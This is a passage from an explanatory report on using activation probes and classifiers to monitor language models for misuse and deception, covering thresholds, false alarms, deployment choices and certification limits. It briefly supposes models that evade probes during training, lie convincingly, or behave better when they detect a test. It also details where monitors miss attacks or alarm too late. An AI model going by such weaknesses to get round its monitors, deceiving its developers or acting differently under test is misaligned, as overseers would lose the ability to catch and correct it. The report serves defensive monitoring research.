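| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

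Averaging a probe's scores over a long text hides short attacks in prompts and short lies in answers. Taking the highest running average catches them but flags more ordinary text. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights it learned on short prompts failed on long ones. The selected probe computes weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It handled long prompts without training on them, which would have cost about 22 times as much, but it still missed many disguised attacks.

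The threshold also reflects Google's priorities, because Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe's score on this measure was close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts with very low probe scores passed, those with very high scores counted as attacks, and Gemini decided the rest. Sending Gemini about 8 per cent of prompts gave fewer weighted errors than using either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

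Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests related to weapons of mass destruction. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe checks the prompt and response of every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives a weight of 0.55 to the probe and 0.45 to the classifier. In a trial on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges passed on were flagged. Most of the probe's false alarms used some computing time but did not affect the user.

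People paid to attack this system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Combining the probe with a text classifier may explain part of this robustness, because their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Anthropic measured these correlations on jailbreak attempts, so they don't show how many false alarms the detectors share on ordinary traffic.

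Both systems monitor for misuse by people. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that neither addresses a model that learns to evade probes during reinforcement learning. The systems' success is good evidence that probes can run on real traffic with little compute, but weak evidence that they would catch a model deceiving its developers.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that a probe would have cut the success rate of recorded attacks from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. An attack counts as blocked if the probe flags it by the end of the response. A system that sends text to the user as the model writes it would need the probe to flag attacks earlier to get the same benefit.

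### From a score to an alarm

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for AI agents that reached an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to give a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. This can happen if the positive cases score above about 92 per cent of the negative ones but below the top 5 per cent. Thresholds meant to give a 10 per cent false-alarm rate gave 18.7 to 20.0 per cent. Gao treats the results as inconclusive because the test had fewer positive cases than the 40 required in advance.

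False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks an agent many times during one task. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 50 checks give a 39 per cent chance of at least one. Operators therefore need to measure false alarms per task as well as per check.

Gao's monitor for a second set of tasks had only 23 independent negative examples for setting its threshold, too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that its false alarm rate is below 10 per cent. Even if none of the 23 sets off the alarm, the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent, since 0.88²³ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 10 per cent would take at least 29 examples without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 1 per cent would take at least 299.

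The operator also has to choose when the probe runs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe inline or alongside the model. An inline probe can stop a response before the next token. Running the probe alongside the model adds no delay, but the alarm may come too late. If an inline probe takes too long, the system can either let the response continue or block it. Blocking makes sense when a single harmful answer could do great damage, but a technical fault then interrupts users.

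The same probe can give different verdicts on the same prompt because computers round numbers differently in different set-ups. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared the verdicts of 768 probes across set-ups. While the model was writing, 0.12 to 0.15 per cent of verdicts changed when it produced the same tokens across set-ups, compared with 12.9 per cent when the tokens differed. To check an alarm, a reviewer should therefore replay the recorded text instead of asking the model to answer again.

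### What to do when the instruments disagree

| Conflict | Likely causes | Next test | Action for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe positive, dictionary silent | The dictionary lost the signal or spread it over many features, or the probe reads a correlate | Split the probe's score between the SAE's reconstruction and its error | Review the transcript if the probe has worked on similar text |
| Feature active, probe negative | The feature's label is misleading, or the probe has not learned this kind of case | Label a sample of texts that activate the feature and score both detectors | Review a sample, but do not block on the feature alone |
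| Probe positive, ablation without effect | The model does not use the direction, has a second copy of the signal, or the estimate of the direction is poor | Steer as well, and train new probes on later layers after the ablation | Keep the alarm, but do not use ablation as a safeguard |
| Steering works, probe no better than guessing | The direction can push the decision but does not vary with it on ordinary text | Train a new probe on labelled cases from real use | Do not use the direction as an alarm |
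| Probe positive, response looks safe | The model refused a harmful request, or the text hides the problem | Use a probe trained on responses, and check factual claims against records | Allow a clear refusal, and review other responses |
| Interventions disagree | The edits differ in size or side effects, or a gradient estimate failed | Compare real edits with random ones at several strengths | Leave the alarm in place, and make no claim about the mechanism |
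| All detectors silent | There is no problem, or none of the detectors covers it | Plant known problems and count how many the detectors find | Keep reviewing random transcripts |

When a probe is positive but no dictionary feature for the concept is active, the researcher can split the probe's score into the parts that come from the dictionary's reconstruction ĥ and its error e, because the score is w·ĥ + w·e plus a constant. Suppose w·h is 3. If ĥ contributes 0.8 and e contributes 2.2, the dictionary has lost most of the signal, so the missing feature is no reason to doubt the probe. If ĥ contributes 2.8, the dictionary has kept the signal, and the researcher can list the features that contribute most. Finding mostly punctuation features would be a good reason to distrust the probe's alarm, while finding many features for secrecy, money and excuses would suggest that no single feature represents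 the concept.

An operator has no reason to stop using a probe as a monitor just because ablating its direction has no effect, but relying on ablation as a safeguard can be dangerous. If the operator ablates the probe's direction to prevent deception, a probe that reads the edited activation gives every answer the same score, whether or not the model still deceives. The operator would need a different detector, or labelled answers, to find out whether the ablation worked.

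A positive probe result often doesn't conflict with a safe-looking response, as the refused request in the Fujitsu study shows. But a successful lie would also look harmless, so if the probe is meant to detect deception, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as test logs, the files an agent changed or the model's answer to the same question without an incentive to lie.

### Alarms, explanations and certificates

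An alarm's past accuracy can justify it even if nobody can explain why it went off. An operator who knows that one in ten alarms of a certain kind has been correct can decide whether to review the next one. Explanations matter more when the alarm leads to a serious step, such as suspending a customer, because the person affected may want to contest that step.

*GateWatch* (2026) builds monitors from logical rules that people can read. In one comparison, the best ordinary probe was more accurate but had no such rule. A readable rule shows why the monitor raised the alarm, though not why the model gave its answer. This helps an operator find errors such as a reliance on question marks.

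Certifying that a model is safe is harder because it depends on what the detectors miss. Suppose reviewers follow up every alarm on n randomly chosen answers and confirm no problems. If the detector catches a share d of the problems, then with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is below about

3/(n × d)

For 3,000 answers and a detector that catches 95 per cent of problems, the limit is about 0.11 per cent. If the detector catches 10 per cent, the limit rises to 1 per cent. If the detection rate d is unknown, the absence of alerts sets no limit.

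Researchers can measure d for a known kind of deception by building a model organism, but not for a problem nobody has imagined, and a good score on one kind of lie doesn't reliably predict the score on another. One team could plant problems in a model while another searches for them without knowing what they are, but the estimate would apply only to problems similar to the planted ones. The sample of answers also has to come from ordinary use, or from tests the model doesn't recognise, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test would make the calculated limit too low.
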